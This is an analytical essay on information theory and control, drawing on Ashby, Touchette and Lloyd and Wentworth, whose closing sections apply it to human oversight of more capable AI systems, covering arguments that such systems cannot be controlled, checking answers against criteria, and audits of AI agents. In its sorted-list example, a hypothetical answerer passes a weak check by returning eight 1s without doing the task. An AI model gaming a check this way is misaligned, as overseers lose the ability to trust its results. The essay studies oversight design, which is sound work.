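In the kitchen, the housekeeper removes 6 bits by leaving the same book out every day, which is the no-feedback term. If she instead makes an informed choice among four books, she can remove up to 2 more bits.

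Only the housekeeper acts without feedback here. The cook goes to the market every day and picks the recipe that suits what he finds. His observations count under I or under ΔH_open, depending on whose moves we call C. If C includes only the housekeeper's moves, then ΔH_open, the no-feedback term, includes everything the cook does with his own information. A large ΔH_open can therefore come from a passive object, such as an earplug, or from a very well-informed cook.

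It can also be 0, as it was for the coin and the dial. Suppose a water bath's temperature is equally likely to be anywhere in a 32-degree range, and the thermostat can only shift it up or down. Shifting every temperature by the same amount leaves the range 32 degrees wide. If the thermometer shows which one-degree interval the temperature is in, the thermostat gets 5 bits and can narrow the range to one degree. If it shows only which four-degree interval, the thermostat gets 3 bits and can narrow the range to four degrees. This is a version of a controller that Touchette and Lloyd analyse, and it uses all the information it gathers.

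For unstable systems, the term is negative. Touchette and Lloyd consider the logistic map, a simple equation that can become chaotic, with small differences growing at each step. If every available action doubles the width of the range of possible states, the entropy rises by 1 bit a step, and a controller has to gather at least 1 bit a step to stop it from rising.

### What one more bit can do

Touchette and Lloyd's abstract says that each bit a controller gathers can reduce the entropy by at most one additional bit. A single bit can sometimes be worth more than one, though the abstract is easily read as ruling this out. A game in *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, an explanation of the theorem, shows how this can happen.

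A computer picks one of the 32 five-digit binary strings at random, and a player submits her own string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000; otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player wants the output to have as little entropy as possible. If she can see some of the digits, she copies those and fills in the rest with 1s. A fixed guess can merge at most two strings into one output, so ΔH_open is 1 bit.

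| Digits she sees | Entropy of the output | Minimum according to the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 4 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 3 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 2 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

The first digit reduces the entropy by less than 0.1 bits and the last by 2.83. The theorem limits the total reduction, and the five digits together remove 4.94 bits. The theorem doesn't imply that information helps. A player who sees all five digits and submits the string with every digit flipped has 5 bits of mutual information but never matches, so the output keeps all 5 bits of its entropy.

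A single bit of information can even reduce the output's entropy by more than one bit when it is the only one the player gets. Suppose the rules change so that after a wrong guess the computer outputs one of the 31 strings other than 00000, at random. The player already knows that the computer has picked one of two equally likely strings. If she guesses, she is right half of the time, and the output has an entropy of 3.48 bits. If somebody gives her the one bit that tells her which string it is, the entropy is 0.

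This is consistent with the theorem because Touchette and Lloyd's 2004 paper defines the no-feedback term as the largest entropy reduction possible without feedback, taken over *all* initial distributions, not just the one the controller faces. A player who starts with no uncertainty can submit the right string every time and leave the entropy at 0, so ΔH_open is 0. The informed player reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0, which is exactly the 1 bit that the theorem allows. Comparing her with the best uninformed player facing the same two strings would wrongly suggest that the theorem is false.

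### Working backwards from results

The inequality also implies that if a controller reduces the entropy by more than ΔH_open, its actions must carry information about the system at least equal to the difference. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* focuses mainly on this implication, because it could let us show that something has information about its surroundings without looking inside it.

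The inference is weak when there is an easy way to get a constant but useless result. In an example from *Goal directed optimisation requires information* (2026), a person succeeds by going out with an umbrella when it rains and without one when it doesn't. Staying at home always fails, so a person with no information can reduce the entropy of the result to 0 by never going out. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that someone who succeeds 99% of the time has any information about the weather, although she obviously does. The post replaces the reduction in entropy with the approach to a goal, stated as a probability distribution over results, and derives a similar inequality with a correction term.

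*Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) gives a minimum for tasks this simple, in which the regulator has to respond correctly to one of two equally likely challenges. If it is wrong a fraction ε of the time, it needs at least 1 − *h*(ε) bits of information about the challenge, where *h*(ε) is the entropy of an event with probability ε. If it rains on half of all days, the person who is wrong 1% of the time must use at least 0.92 bits about the weather each day. According to the paper, this bound disappears if the challenges are predictable, if the regulator already has the information, or if one response works against every challenge. For example, someone who lives where it always rains can take an umbrella every day without checking the weather.

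Inferences of this kind have a precedent in the good regulator theorem, according to which the best possible controller of a system must contain a model of that system. The proof covers only limited settings. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) gives a version that replaces entropy with the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence, so it applies to a single run rather than an average. In this version, each additional bit by which the regulator simplifies the output halves the upper limit on the probability that the regulator and its world share only a given amount of information.

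In *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) found a case in which every bit of a choice is informed. An agent in a world with *n* states and *m* actions needs a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state. There are *m*ⁿ such policies, so choosing one takes *n* log₂ *m* bits, or 20 bits for ten states and four actions. They prove that if all possible rules for how the world changes are equally likely, an optimal policy conveys exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits about those rules. Similarly, the choice of the overseer who chooses once and leaves can carry information about how the world works, even if it can't respond to what happens later. The exact figure depends on treating all possible worlds as equally likely, the sort of assumption Häggström objected to in Dembski and Marks.

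### Wentworth's conjecture

In *How Many Bits Of Optimization Can One Bit Of Observation Unlock?* (2023), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth asked for a proof or disproof of the conjecture that a system that observes *n* additional bits can perform at most *n* additional bits of optimisation. This conjecture sounds much like the theorem.

In his set-up, somebody gives the system a goal, which is a long random string of bits. The system makes an observation that is independent of the goal, then takes an action that can depend on both. The action and the observation together determine the outcome, perhaps with some noise. He measures bits of optimisation by the mutual information between the goal and the outcome under the best available way of choosing actions, rather than by the fall in entropy. This is how much an onlooker could learn about the goal from the outcome.

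This measures what Ashby calls control rather than regulation. The system acts as a regulator that receives instructions from C, and the measure is how many of C's bits reach the outcome.

The conjecture holds in Wentworth's first example, where the action, the observation and the outcome are one bit each, and the outcome is 1 if the action and observation differ. The observation is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so if the system can't see it, the outcome is random whatever the system does, and the system performs 0 bits of optimisation. If the system can see the observation, it can make the outcome 0 or 1 as the goal requires, and performs 1 bit of optimisation.

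Wentworth eventually posted an answer showing that the conjecture is false. Suppose an action consists of a million-bit message and a guess at a random 50-bit password. If the guess is right, the outcome is the message, and if it is wrong, the outcome is 0. Without the password, the system guesses right once in 2⁵⁰ attempts and performs about a billionth of a bit of optimisation on average. With the password, it performs about a million bits. Observing 50 bits therefore adds nearly a million bits of optimisation. Wentworth credits a commenter, Yair Halberstadt, with the attempts that led to this example.

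Observing a single bit can also add more than one bit. Suppose the action is a 20-digit binary number, and the outcome is that number if its last digit matches a hidden bit, and 0 otherwise. A system that knows the hidden bit can choose the other 19 digits freely and gets 19 bits through every time, while a system that doesn't know it loses half of its messages and averages about 10 bits, so observing the hidden bit adds about 9 bits.

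Wentworth then asked what the true limit is, and suggested that one bit of observation might at most double the amount of optimisation. He left the question open, noting that doubling can't be the whole answer because in his first example one bit of observation took the system from 0 bits of optimisation to 1.

A follow-up, *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (2023), looked for a limit in a world more like ours. The microscopic laws of physics are reversible, so a lock can't copy a message over whatever was there before, since that would destroy information. The post therefore replaced copying with swapping. It modeled the world as a string of bits whose laws are operations such as "if these two bits are equal, swap those two", and again found no limit.

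He did find some practical constraints. The world must already contain something that works like a lock, and the system must know the rules as well as the password. The rules, written out in full, take more bits than the system gains, because each single-bit swap requires the addresses of four bits. But an instruction to swap two whole blocks can be short, so he doubted that anyone could turn this into a theorem.

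A commenter objected that the power comes mainly from the extra knowledge. Somebody with the 40-bit login details of a rich player in an online game may gain a great deal of power there, but only if they know how the game works. This seems right, but it doesn't save the conjecture, which was about additional observations. The system could have known the rules all along and still performed almost no optimisation until it learned the password.

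The password example doesn't conflict with Touchette and Lloyd's theorem either. The theorem limits how much a system can reduce variation in the outcome, whereas a system that gets a million-bit message through increases that variation. The million bits come from the goal, and the password only lets them reach the outcome.

However, optimisation in Wentworth's sense has a limit that no observation can remove. Even an onlooker who knows everything the system observed can learn about its goal only through its action, and if there are M possible actions, she can learn at most log₂ M bits. This is no obstacle in the password example, which has more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible actions. But an overseer whose only action is to choose one of 1,024 criteria can get at most 10 bits of information about her own goals into the outcome, however many passwords she knows.

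## Where selection beyond the overseer's own choice comes from

An overseer who chooses between two criteria makes a 1-bit choice, but the criterion she picks can exert 40 bits of selection on a trillion outcomes. Under Ashby's law, selection can't come from nowhere, so something other than her choice has to supply the other 39 bits. Ashby discusses what could supply them in much of the last two chapters of his book and in most of his paper on intelligence-amplifiers.

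### Selecting what will do the selecting

In the paper reprinted in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, Ashby describes selection in two stages. The designer makes a small selection, which starts a process that makes a large one. Ashby's model is a gardener who chooses one of several sieves, which then separates the stones from the soil. Similarly, the directors of a firm appoint a personnel manager and leave the hiring to him.

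Suppose the gardener has four sieves and shovels 1,000 lumps onto one of them, and each lump is equally likely to fall through or stay. The sieve produces one of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible ways to divide the lumps into two heaps. Choosing the sieve therefore takes 2 bits, while the sieve exerts 1,000 bits of selection. The gardener doesn't have to inspect the lumps, because each lump's size determines whether it passes through the mesh.

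Ashby's homeostat selected settings that steadied its needles, without anyone knowing in advance which ones would. When two machines affect each other, the pair can stay at rest only in a state where each would rest, given what the other is doing. Each machine can therefore veto the other's resting states, and one part of the homeostat vetoed any state in which the needles weren't stable at their central positions. The settings came from a table of random numbers, which supplied about 300,000 combinations.

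Selecting one combination out of 300,000 takes 18.2 bits. The homeostat needs to make a smaller selection if several combinations work. If one in a hundred steadies the needles, it selects 6.6 bits each time a bystander scrambles the connections, with no further help from its designer.

Ashby proves that if a machine of this kind settles, it settles in a state that meets the condition. The theorem doesn't establish that the machine will settle, or how long that might take.

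### The thermostat's year

In his book, Ashby gives figures for a simpler machine, a thermostat. Suppose keeping a water bath at a certain temperature takes 100 corrections a day for a year. Each correction either raises or lowers the temperature, which is a selection of 1 bit, so the year's corrections come to 36,500 bits. The owner could make them all himself. But if making a thermostat takes him 1,000 bits of selection, those bits lead to 36,500 bits of correct selection, an amplification of about 36.

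The ratio depends on how long the thermostat runs. After ten days it has made 1,000 corrections and the ratio is 1, and after two years the ratio is 73. Someone who needs the bath for only a week would use fewer bits by correcting the temperature by hand. Ashby applied the same reasoning to learning in *Volume 18 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* (1953–1954), where he noted that learning is worthwhile only when the disturbance will be repeated.

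To be right, the corrections have to carry information about the disturbances. The designer had none of this information, since he finished his work before the year began. The thermostat gets it from the water, one reading at a time, and the designer's 1,000 bits determine only what it does with each reading.

In a more extreme example, fluctuations in the mains voltage threaten a man's apparatus hundreds of times a second, far too fast for him to correct by hand. He has a catalogue that offers a television set, a mains stabiliser and a frequency changer. Choosing the stabiliser takes log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If it makes just 100 one-bit corrections a second, it makes more than 3 billion bits of selection in a year. Ashby admits that the man's dependence on the manufacturer is "blatant", but says a crane driver depends just as blatantly on his power supply.

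### Supplementation

Ashby calls this kind of help supplementation. In one of his examples, a husband decides that the family's new car must cost less than £1000 and leaves the rest to his wife, who narrows the choice to two models and then tosses a coin. If the dealer again has 64 models, 16 of them under £1000, the husband supplies 2 bits of the selection, his wife 3 and the coin 1. Together they supply the 6 bits needed to pick one model.

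**Chance.** The coin completes the selection but doesn't improve it. If the wife wants the more reliable of the two cars, the coin will pick it half the time. Ashby says in *What is an intelligent machine?* that people and computers alike can make appropriate selections, to a degree better than chance, only by receiving and processing information. The coin toss carries no information about reliability, so it contributes 1 bit to selecting a car but 0 bits to selecting the more reliable one.

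Chance is still useful as a source of things to try. In the homeostat, the random numbers supply combinations, and the part with the veto determines which one stays. For this purpose, Ashby calls a source random if it is uncorrelated with the system it is used on. The digits of π are completely determined, but they would probably do for assigning treatments to plots in an agricultural experiment. Yesterday's price of a gold share would do for an experiment with a rat in a maze, but not for an experiment on part of the financial system.

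**The environment.** Ashby describes twenty men who have to control the temperature and humidity of 2,000 rooms. They may not be able to keep up if they adjust the controls themselves, but they may succeed by building and maintaining air-conditioners. Each air-conditioner then measures the temperature and humidity of its own room, so this information doesn't have to pass through the men.

He thinks mammals use the same method. Genes can specify only so much of a brain, so they build mechanisms that develop the rest of it after birth instead of specifying every response. The environment supplies much of what the adult brain needs, and the adult can regulate more than the genes could have specified directly.

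**Earlier designers.** The man with the catalogue relies on the people who designed the stabiliser. In Ashby's view, they were regulators too, because they had to steer their materials towards a particular machine and away from all the others. Every regulator therefore needs an earlier regulator to make it. Ashby ends this regress with natural selection, which has acted for as long as life has existed and favours organisms that regulate well. Dembski would then ask where an environment that favours them came from.

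### What the checker supplies

A checker is also a source of selection, which is easy to overlook because the overseer has already written the criterion. Suppose the criterion accepts a fraction *p* of outcomes, and the answerer doesn't know which ones. The answerer submits outcomes drawn at random, with replacement, until the checker accepts one. This takes 1/*p* trials on average.

The checker sends one of two signals after each trial, "accept" with probability *p* or "reject" with probability 1 − *p*. The entropy of one signal is

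*h*(*p*) = *p* log₂(1/*p*) + (1 − *p*) log₂(1/(1 − *p*)).

Since there are 1/*p* signals on average, together they carry

*h*(*p*)/*p* = log₂(1/*p*) + ((1 − *p*)/*p*) log₂(1/(1 − *p*)) bits.

The criterion exerts log₂(1/*p*) bits of selection. If *p* is 1/1,024, this is 10 bits, all from the one acceptance. Each rejection carries only 0.0014 bits because rejections are almost certain, but the 1,023 rejections that occur on average add 1.44 bits, for a total of 11.44 bits over 1,024 trials.

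The signals always carry at least as many bits as the criterion exerts, because the other term can't be negative. An overseer who picks the criterion from a list of two and does nothing more supplies 1 bit, which determines the condition the checker applies. The checker supplies the rest of the selection by comparing one outcome after another with that condition. Ashby wrote in his journal that trials are good because "they bring information".

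The trouble is how little information each trial brings. The table shows what happens if the checker needs a minute for each one.

| Selection bits | Average number of trials | Bits in the checker's signals | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 minutes |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11.44 | 17 hours |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 21.44 | 2 years |
| 40 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 41.44 | 2.1 million years |

Once the criterion is fairly strict, each further bit of selection adds about one bit to the signals but doubles the checker's work. An overseer can write a 40-bit criterion as easily as a 10-bit one, but if the answerer is blind, she will never see an outcome that satisfies the 40-bit one.

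Remembering failures helps a little. A pair of Ashby's exercises involves searching a shuffled pack of 52 cards for a particular card. Someone who returns each wrong card and reshuffles looks at 52 cards on average, and the answers carry 7.13 bits. Someone who goes through the pack in order looks at 26.5 cards on average, and the answers carry 5.70 bits, exactly the number needed to pick one card from 52. The orderly search takes about half as long, so it would still need about 1 million years where the blind search needs 2 million.

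### Searching by halves

Ashby knew that critics might dismiss his method as too slow. His reply in the book begins with a search for one particular atom in the visible universe, which he estimates to be a selection of 1 from about 10⁷³. A machine that tested a million atoms a second would need about 3 × 10⁵⁷ centuries to finish. If the searcher can instead ask which half of the universe contains the atom, then which half of that half, and so on, he needs only 243 questions, because 10⁷³ is about 2 to the power 242.5. At one question a second, he finds the atom in just over four minutes.

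Halving is efficient because each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, so it carries a full bit. Ten such questions are enough to find the one acceptable outcome among 1,024. Asking instead whether a particular outcome is acceptable only separates it from the 1,023 others, and the answer is nearly always no.

An accept/reject criterion therefore doesn't by itself permit halving. The checker can judge the outcome in front of it, but halving requires a judgement about a group of outcomes, most of which nobody has examined. Ashby introduces the method with the words "assuming it possible", which is a large assumption. Whoever answers the 243 questions must know where the atom is or have an instrument that can detect whether it is anywhere in half a universe. The four minutes are the time it would take to communicate the atom's location to someone else. Ashby's paper likewise describes the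 lower limit on search time as the least time in which one could write the solution down in binary notation.

Ashby's secretary can use halving because someone has put the telephone directory in alphabetical order. She opens it in the middle, checks whether Green comes before or after that page, and repeats this with the half that remains. Sixteen comparisons are enough for 50,000 names. If the entries were in random order, she would have to read 25,000 of them on average, even though the criterion "the number listed for Green" would still exert 15.6 bits of selection.

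Her search is short because the directory's compilers had already put the entries in order. Putting 50,000 entries in one particular order is a selection of about 708,000 bits from all the possible orders. That would be far too much work for a single telephone call, but the compilers did it once and every subscriber can use the result.

### Where a skilled answerer's shortcut comes from

Suppose an overseer asks for a whole number strictly between 1 and 8,051 that divides 8,051 exactly. Of the 8,049 candidates, only 83 and 97 pass, so the criterion exerts about 12 bits of selection. An answerer who guesses at random needs about 4,000 guesses on average. One who starts at 2 and works upwards reaches 83 on the 82nd attempt. A third notices that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), and submits 83 on the first attempt.

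In each case, the checker divides 8,051 by the number it receives. The third answerer needs only one check because it already knows some algebra. It doesn't need to observe anything in this example, since arithmetic determines which numbers pass, and it can work out the answer from the criterion. The 12 bits measure how rare such answers are among numbers, not how much anyone had to observe.

More often, a shortcut depends on knowing something about where acceptable outcomes tend to be. *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius* describes a board with 40 black squares and the rest white. If the black squares are scattered at random, a searcher needs about 3.6 trials on average to find one. (The reprint gives the number of squares as 114, but 3.6 trials fits a board of 144.) If he knows that they occur in chequered blocks separated by white blocks, he can leave a white block as soon as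 he meets two white squares in a row, and the average falls to about 2.4. The black squares are equally common in both cases, and the searcher saves time because somebody has already learned the pattern.

Ashby lists other shortcuts in the same paper. Adams and Leverrier found Neptune in a few months with pencil and paper, whereas a telescope search might have taken a lifetime. An aircraft designer can move directly towards a better wing as long as small changes in shape make small changes in performance. Near the speed of sound this stops being true, and finding the best design takes more work.

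Rules also narrow a search. Ashby imagines ten white and ten black chessmen, each able to move to about six squares, and wants to find White's best next two moves, allowing for Black's replies. The rules of chess let a player move only one man at a time, so there are about 60 possibilities at each step and 60⁴, or about 13 million, in all. A machine checking a million a second would take 13 seconds. Ashby mistakenly treats all ten men as moving at once, so he counts 6¹⁰ possibilities at each step and about 6⁴⁰ in all, which would take the same machine nearly a billion billion years.

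The most powerful shortcut on Ashby's list is to search for the parts of a solution separately. Suppose a solution has 1,000 components with 100 possible values each. There are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, and testing one a second would take a number of years with nearly 2,000 digits. Testing a million every microsecond would remove only 12 of those digits. But if the searcher can find the right value of each component independently, there are only 100,000 values to test, and testing one a second would take a little over a day.

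This works only if the searcher can tell when a single component is right, as the burglar could when the lock clicked. The world must also be made up of largely independent parts. Ashby believed that it usually is, and that we take this for granted. If every variable affected every other, he says, turning a page of his book might change the lights and move the table, and no organised form of life could persist.

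An overseer can provide some of the same help by setting intermediate goals. ashby.info's *Chess*, an index to Ashby's journal entries on the subject, summarises a 1961 entry, which notes that knowing the goal, and especially intermediate goals, can cut search time "fabulously". Suppose a criterion exerts 20 bits of selection, so blind trial takes about a million attempts. If it splits into two 10-bit criteria, and the answerer can keep what passed the first while searching for what passes the second, the search takes about 2,000 attempts. However, somebody has to know which intermediate goals lead towards the final one, because a wrong split could lead the answerer to keep something that can never become a solution.

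A shortcut thus moves selection to an earlier time or another place. A mathematician whose drafts are valid proofs 90% of the time needs 1.11 attempts on average, and the checker's signals carry only 0.52 bits in total. Most of the selection happens while she thinks about the problem, before the checker sees anything, and some of it happened years earlier, when teachers marked her exercises. Even the method of searching well has to be acquired, and Ashby observed in a 1954 journal entry that "how to dichotomise" takes time to learn.

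### Can a machine select only what its designer made it select?

Ashby expected critics to object that a machine can't exert more selection than its designer can, because the designer made it and it can select only what he made it select. He thought the argument plausible enough to need a careful answer.

He first compares it to an argument that medieval engineers must often have made about levers and pulleys, that no machine can amplify a man's power because it can't put out more work than he puts in. Yet a modern stoker keeps a factory turning by shovelling coal. His muscles supply only the energy to lift the coal into the furnace, and the burning coal drives the wheels. Energy is conserved in both stages, but the amount in one hardly limits the amount in the other.

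The analogy shows that the critics' conclusion doesn't follow, but it doesn't show that selection can work in the same way. The homeostat is better evidence, because it finds combinations that its designer didn't foresee. A critic could reply that the designer supplied the table of random numbers, and therefore supplied every combination the machine would ever try. Ashby answers by replacing the table with a noisy vacuum tube or some other source of random variation, so that the designer supplies neither the solution nor a list that contains it.

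Ashby had also written a paper on the question, "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?" (1952). The introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius* connects it to the argument from design, which rests on the premise, taken as self-evident, that a machine can't show more design than its designer put in. Ashby concluded that a machine can, if the designer builds it to use information from its own experience. The complete designer of such a machine is its builder together with the environment that keeps supplying it with information.

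Krippendorff's *Intelligence Amplification* illustrates the condition with two chess programs. If the programmer specifies all the good moves, the program can be no better than the programmer. A program that works out more alternatives than the programmer could, and keeps an improving record of its successes and failures, can come to make better decisions. Krippendorff adds that the designer doesn't need to know the full range of alternatives from which the machine selects.

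The objection is right that a machine with a working checker can deliver only what the criterion accepts, and in that sense it selects only what somebody made it select. But the overseer can choose the criterion without knowing which outcome will meet it. If she asks for a divisor of 8,051, she can say what would count as an answer and recognise one when she sees it, without knowing that 83 is one or being able to find one herself.

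### Amplification by robbery

Ashby was unsure for a time whether to call any of this amplification. In 1953 he wrote in his journal that an amplifier "works by robbery" and that the homeostat doesn't amplify. In 1954 he wrote that it does amplify and marked the earlier entry as contradicted.

By the time Ashby finished *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, he had decided that both views were right. To a theoretician there is "no real amplification", because a crane never puts out more power than the total that goes in. The driver draws on coal or some other source, and Ashby compares him to a boy whose father does the heavy lifting. But the man who has to load ships cares only that moving a small handle lifts a locomotive. For him the amplification is real, since without it he might not be able to do the job.

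The same is true of selection bits. If we count everything that contributed, including the checker's signals, the directory's compilers and the readings from the water, we account for all the selection. The thermostat's ratio of 36 appears only when we compare the whole year's selection with one person's share of it.

Ashby advises the designer to keep the source of supplementation in mind, and the user to forget about it and just use the tool. That is reasonable for someone with a good thermostat, but an overseer who follows this advice may not notice when the source fails. If Green has moved and the directory still lists his old number, the secretary's selection is still 15.6 bits, but it connects her employer to a stranger.

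## Checking the answers of a more capable AI system

Some writers use the law of requisite variety to argue that people can't control an AI system more capable than themselves, because it could do far more things than they have responses for. A common reply is that overseers don't need a separate response to each thing the system could do, because checking an answer can be far easier than finding it.

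### The objection from requisite variety

The blog post *Requisite Variety* introduces the objection with a robot vacuum cleaner. Its owner has four rooms and a remote control with three buttons, each of which sends the cleaner to one room, so there is at least one room he can't tell it to clean. The post then imagines people monitoring an artificial general intelligence, an AI system that can do more or less any intellectual work people can. The system is truthful, spots every potential problem and asks for a decision whenever it is unsure. But people can think only so fast, so if the questions multiply as the system grows, they eventually fall behind, even though the system wants them to stay in charge.

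If the group can answer 100 yes-or-no questions a day and the system has 10,000, the system must settle the other 9,900 without the group's answers. Ashby's general had the same problem with his orders.

The post also lists ways people might keep up. They might learn to process information faster. The number of important decisions might stay the same while the system grows, though the post says this would be extremely lucky. Or people might need to send only a finite message about what they want, after which the system would need no monitoring.

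In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy cites the law of requisite variety, among many impossibility results from other fields, to argue that nobody can fully control a superintelligence, an AI system far more intelligent than people. He says that a regulator needs a model of what it regulates, and that people can't model a superintelligence. He also says that a superintelligence would face nearly infinite possibilities in the real world, so it would need to create new knowledge to have enough variety to be safe. Limiting its creative outputs would then take away the variety it needs. The 2022 journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, keeps this passage almost word for word.

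The argument about creative outputs leaves out the difference between limiting what a system may do in each situation and limiting what it may do overall. In Ashby's nine-cell game, the order "produce an *a*" leaves R only one acceptable reply to each of D's moves, a selection of 1.58 bits. But that reply is different for each move, so R still uses all three replies and keeps its full 1.58 bits of variety. Banning the reply γ altogether, by contrast, would prevent R from producing an *a* when D plays 3. A criterion can therefore be very strict without reducing a system's variety, as long as what it accepts depends on the situation.

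The argument about models is harder to answer. The good regulator theorem covers only limited settings, but an overseer who has no idea how a system will behave is clearly in a weak position. Yampolskiy also considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and asks for complete control of it with complete certainty. He accepts that people can verify and fully control a simple program that plays noughts and crosses, and he thinks "safer AI" is possible, but he doesn't think partial safety is enough when humanity's survival is at stake. Ashby's law can't settle how much regulation is enough, since it only limits how much is possible.

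Both versions of the objection also leave open who has to supply the variety. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It separates the entity that sets the goals from the system used to achieve them, and the system, rather than the entity, needs requisite variety. On this definition, people could control what they care about without directing an AI's individual actions. But the paper has three other conditions for control. The entity must be able to set and change goals, the system needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and the system's parts must have sufficiently aligned goals. The last condition matters a great deal if an AI supplies most of the variety.

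*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) applies the law to audits of AI agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out series of actions. An audit acts once, while the agents keep producing new behaviour, so the paper concludes that a single audit is the wrong kind of mechanism to rely on alone, though it calls this an application of the law and not a proof. The supervisor's card at the water bath had the same weakness, since it stayed the same whatever happened. But an auditor could also install a test that runs on every action the agents take. Such a test could meet all of the paper's requirements for regulating a legal condition, which are that somebody can measure the condition, that a channel reports it, and that a decision rule connects the report to an intervention.

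### Easier to check than to find

Sorting, like finding a divisor of 8,051, is easier to check than to do. Any method that sorts 1,000 names by comparing two at a time needs at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case, because the names could start in any of about 2⁸⁵²⁹ orders. Checking that the resulting list is in order takes 999.

Ashby's own account of intelligence supports the reply. In a later text that Yampolskiy quotes, Ashby says intelligence tests measure a person's power of appropriate selection, since the person must pick one of a few right answers out of many possible ones. Picking the only right answer out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. Saying whether a given answer is right takes at most 1 bit, although working out the verdict may still take a lot of effort.

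Checking an answer isn't always easier than producing one. Writing a program that eventually stops is easy, but no method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem, which extends this result to any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. He argues that this rules out an automatic test of whether an AI system is safe.

However, an overseer could accept only programs that come with a proof that they stop, and have a machine check each proof line by line. She would reject many good programs, so her criterion would exert more selection than she needs, but no program that passed would run forever. She could also check answers instead of the program that produces them. For example, she can easily check whether a program has sorted a particular list, even though it may be hard to prove that the program sorts every list correctly.

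Yampolskiy considers a related reply, that engineers can design AI systems to be verifiable rather than deal with arbitrary ones. He agrees that they could in theory but doubts that they will. About 10,000 people attend a leading machine learning conference and about 100 attend its safety workshop, so he puts the chance that safety-minded researchers will build the first general AI at about 1%. If they are ten times as productive as their colleagues, he says, the chance rises to about 9%. Conference attendance is a poor basis for such an estimate, but his doubt is reasonable, because a verifiable design helps only if somebody uses it.

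In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike claims that checking academic research, including research on alignment, is easier than producing it. When an audience member brings up digital signatures, which anyone can verify but which are very hard to produce without a secret key, Leike says the real question is whether checking is easier for the tasks we are interested in.

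Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it and still be too hard for an overseer. If finding an answer would take people a million hours and checking it takes a thousandth as long, checking still takes a thousand hours. An overseer may also be able to check one aspect of an answer but not another. For example, anyone can tell whether a new refrigerator is cold, but few buyers can tell whether it will break down in three years.

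Plans are particularly hard to check. Ashby imagined asking a machine for a way to organise society that would keep unemployment below 100,000. A government could check the machine's plan by adopting it and counting the unemployed, but only after the plan had taken effect. To check the plan in advance, it would have to predict what millions of people would do.

An overseer who judges answers by their results resembles what Ashby calls an error-controlled regulator. Such a regulator gets information about disturbances only through the errors it is meant to prevent. The smaller it keeps those errors, the less information it gets, so it can never be perfect. Checking each answer before anyone acts on it avoids this problem, but only if the answer already contains enough information to judge it.

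### What remains for the overseer

Suppose checking works. The overseer writes a criterion, a checker applies it to every answer, and in every situation the AI system finds an answer that passes. If every answer that passes is good, she doesn't need a second criterion. A table whose columns are her criteria then needs only one column, so the law requires 0 bits of variety from her.

*Requisite Variety* allows for this by defining the requisite variety of a set of disturbances as the smallest number of responses that includes a suitable one for each disturbance. The owner of the vacuum cleaner needs four buttons if each stands for a particular room, but a single button that meant "clean the dirtiest room" would be enough. No room would stay dirty for long, though he couldn't use that button to send the cleaner to the kitchen whenever he liked.

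The criterion may exert a huge number of bits of selection, but the AI system and the checker do that selecting. The overseer only has to choose a suitable criterion, which takes log₂(M/G) bits if G of the M criteria she could write are suitable. How much she has to do therefore depends on how rare suitable criteria are, not on how rare acceptable answers are.

The number of bits in the overseer's choice also measures how much say she has. *The Queen's Dilemma* warns that even perfectly aligned AI systems might restrict human agency. Suppose a system offers its overseer two goals to choose from instead of 1,024 because she is slow. Her choice falls from 10 bits to 1. If each goal is as hard to meet as before, the number of bits of selection stays the same, even though she could have lost most of her control.

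### Two specifications for a sorted list

Suppose an overseer wants to have a list sorted, and the list contains each whole number from 1 to 8 once. An answer is any list of eight entries drawn from those numbers, with repeats allowed, so there are 8⁸, or 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million), possible answers. We give them equal weights.

She is deciding between two specifications. The first, "is in order", accepts any list whose entries never decrease. Such a list depends only on how many times it contains each number, and there are 6,435 such lists. The second, "is in order and rearranges the given list", accepts only 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8. The table adds two criteria for comparison.

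| Criterion | Answers accepted | Selection bits | Accepts the right answer? | Accepts eight 1s? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is in order | 6,435 | 11.35 | Yes | Yes |
| Rearranges the given list | 40,320 | 8.70 | Yes | No |
| Is in order and rearranges the given list | 1 | 24 | Yes | No |
| Consists of eight 1s | 1 | 24 | No | Yes |

Choosing between her two specifications takes 1 bit. If she picks the weaker one, the remaining 12.65 bits of selection depend on how the answerer chooses among the lists that pass. An answerer that chooses at random will be right once in 6,435 times. A helpful one will give her the right list anyway. One that passes with the least effort can return eight 1s without reading her list.

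Making the answerer more capable doesn't solve this. All three answerers satisfy the criterion every time, and the third does so with hardly any work. A strict criterion isn't necessarily good either. "Consists of eight 1s" exerts the full 24 bits of selection but rejects the only answer she wants.

Among the 6,435 answers that satisfy "is in order", "rearranges the given list" removes all but one. By itself it exerts only 8.70 bits of selection, so it looks like the less important half of the specification, and someone who considers each requirement alone could easily miss its omission.

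Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" (2007) argues that no wish is safe unless it covers everything the person making it values. Yudkowsky imagines a device that resets time until a condition its user has specified comes true. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks for her to be far from the building's centre. The building explodes and throws her out, which meets the condition but kills her. If he had also asked for her to be alive, she might have survived with terrible injuries.

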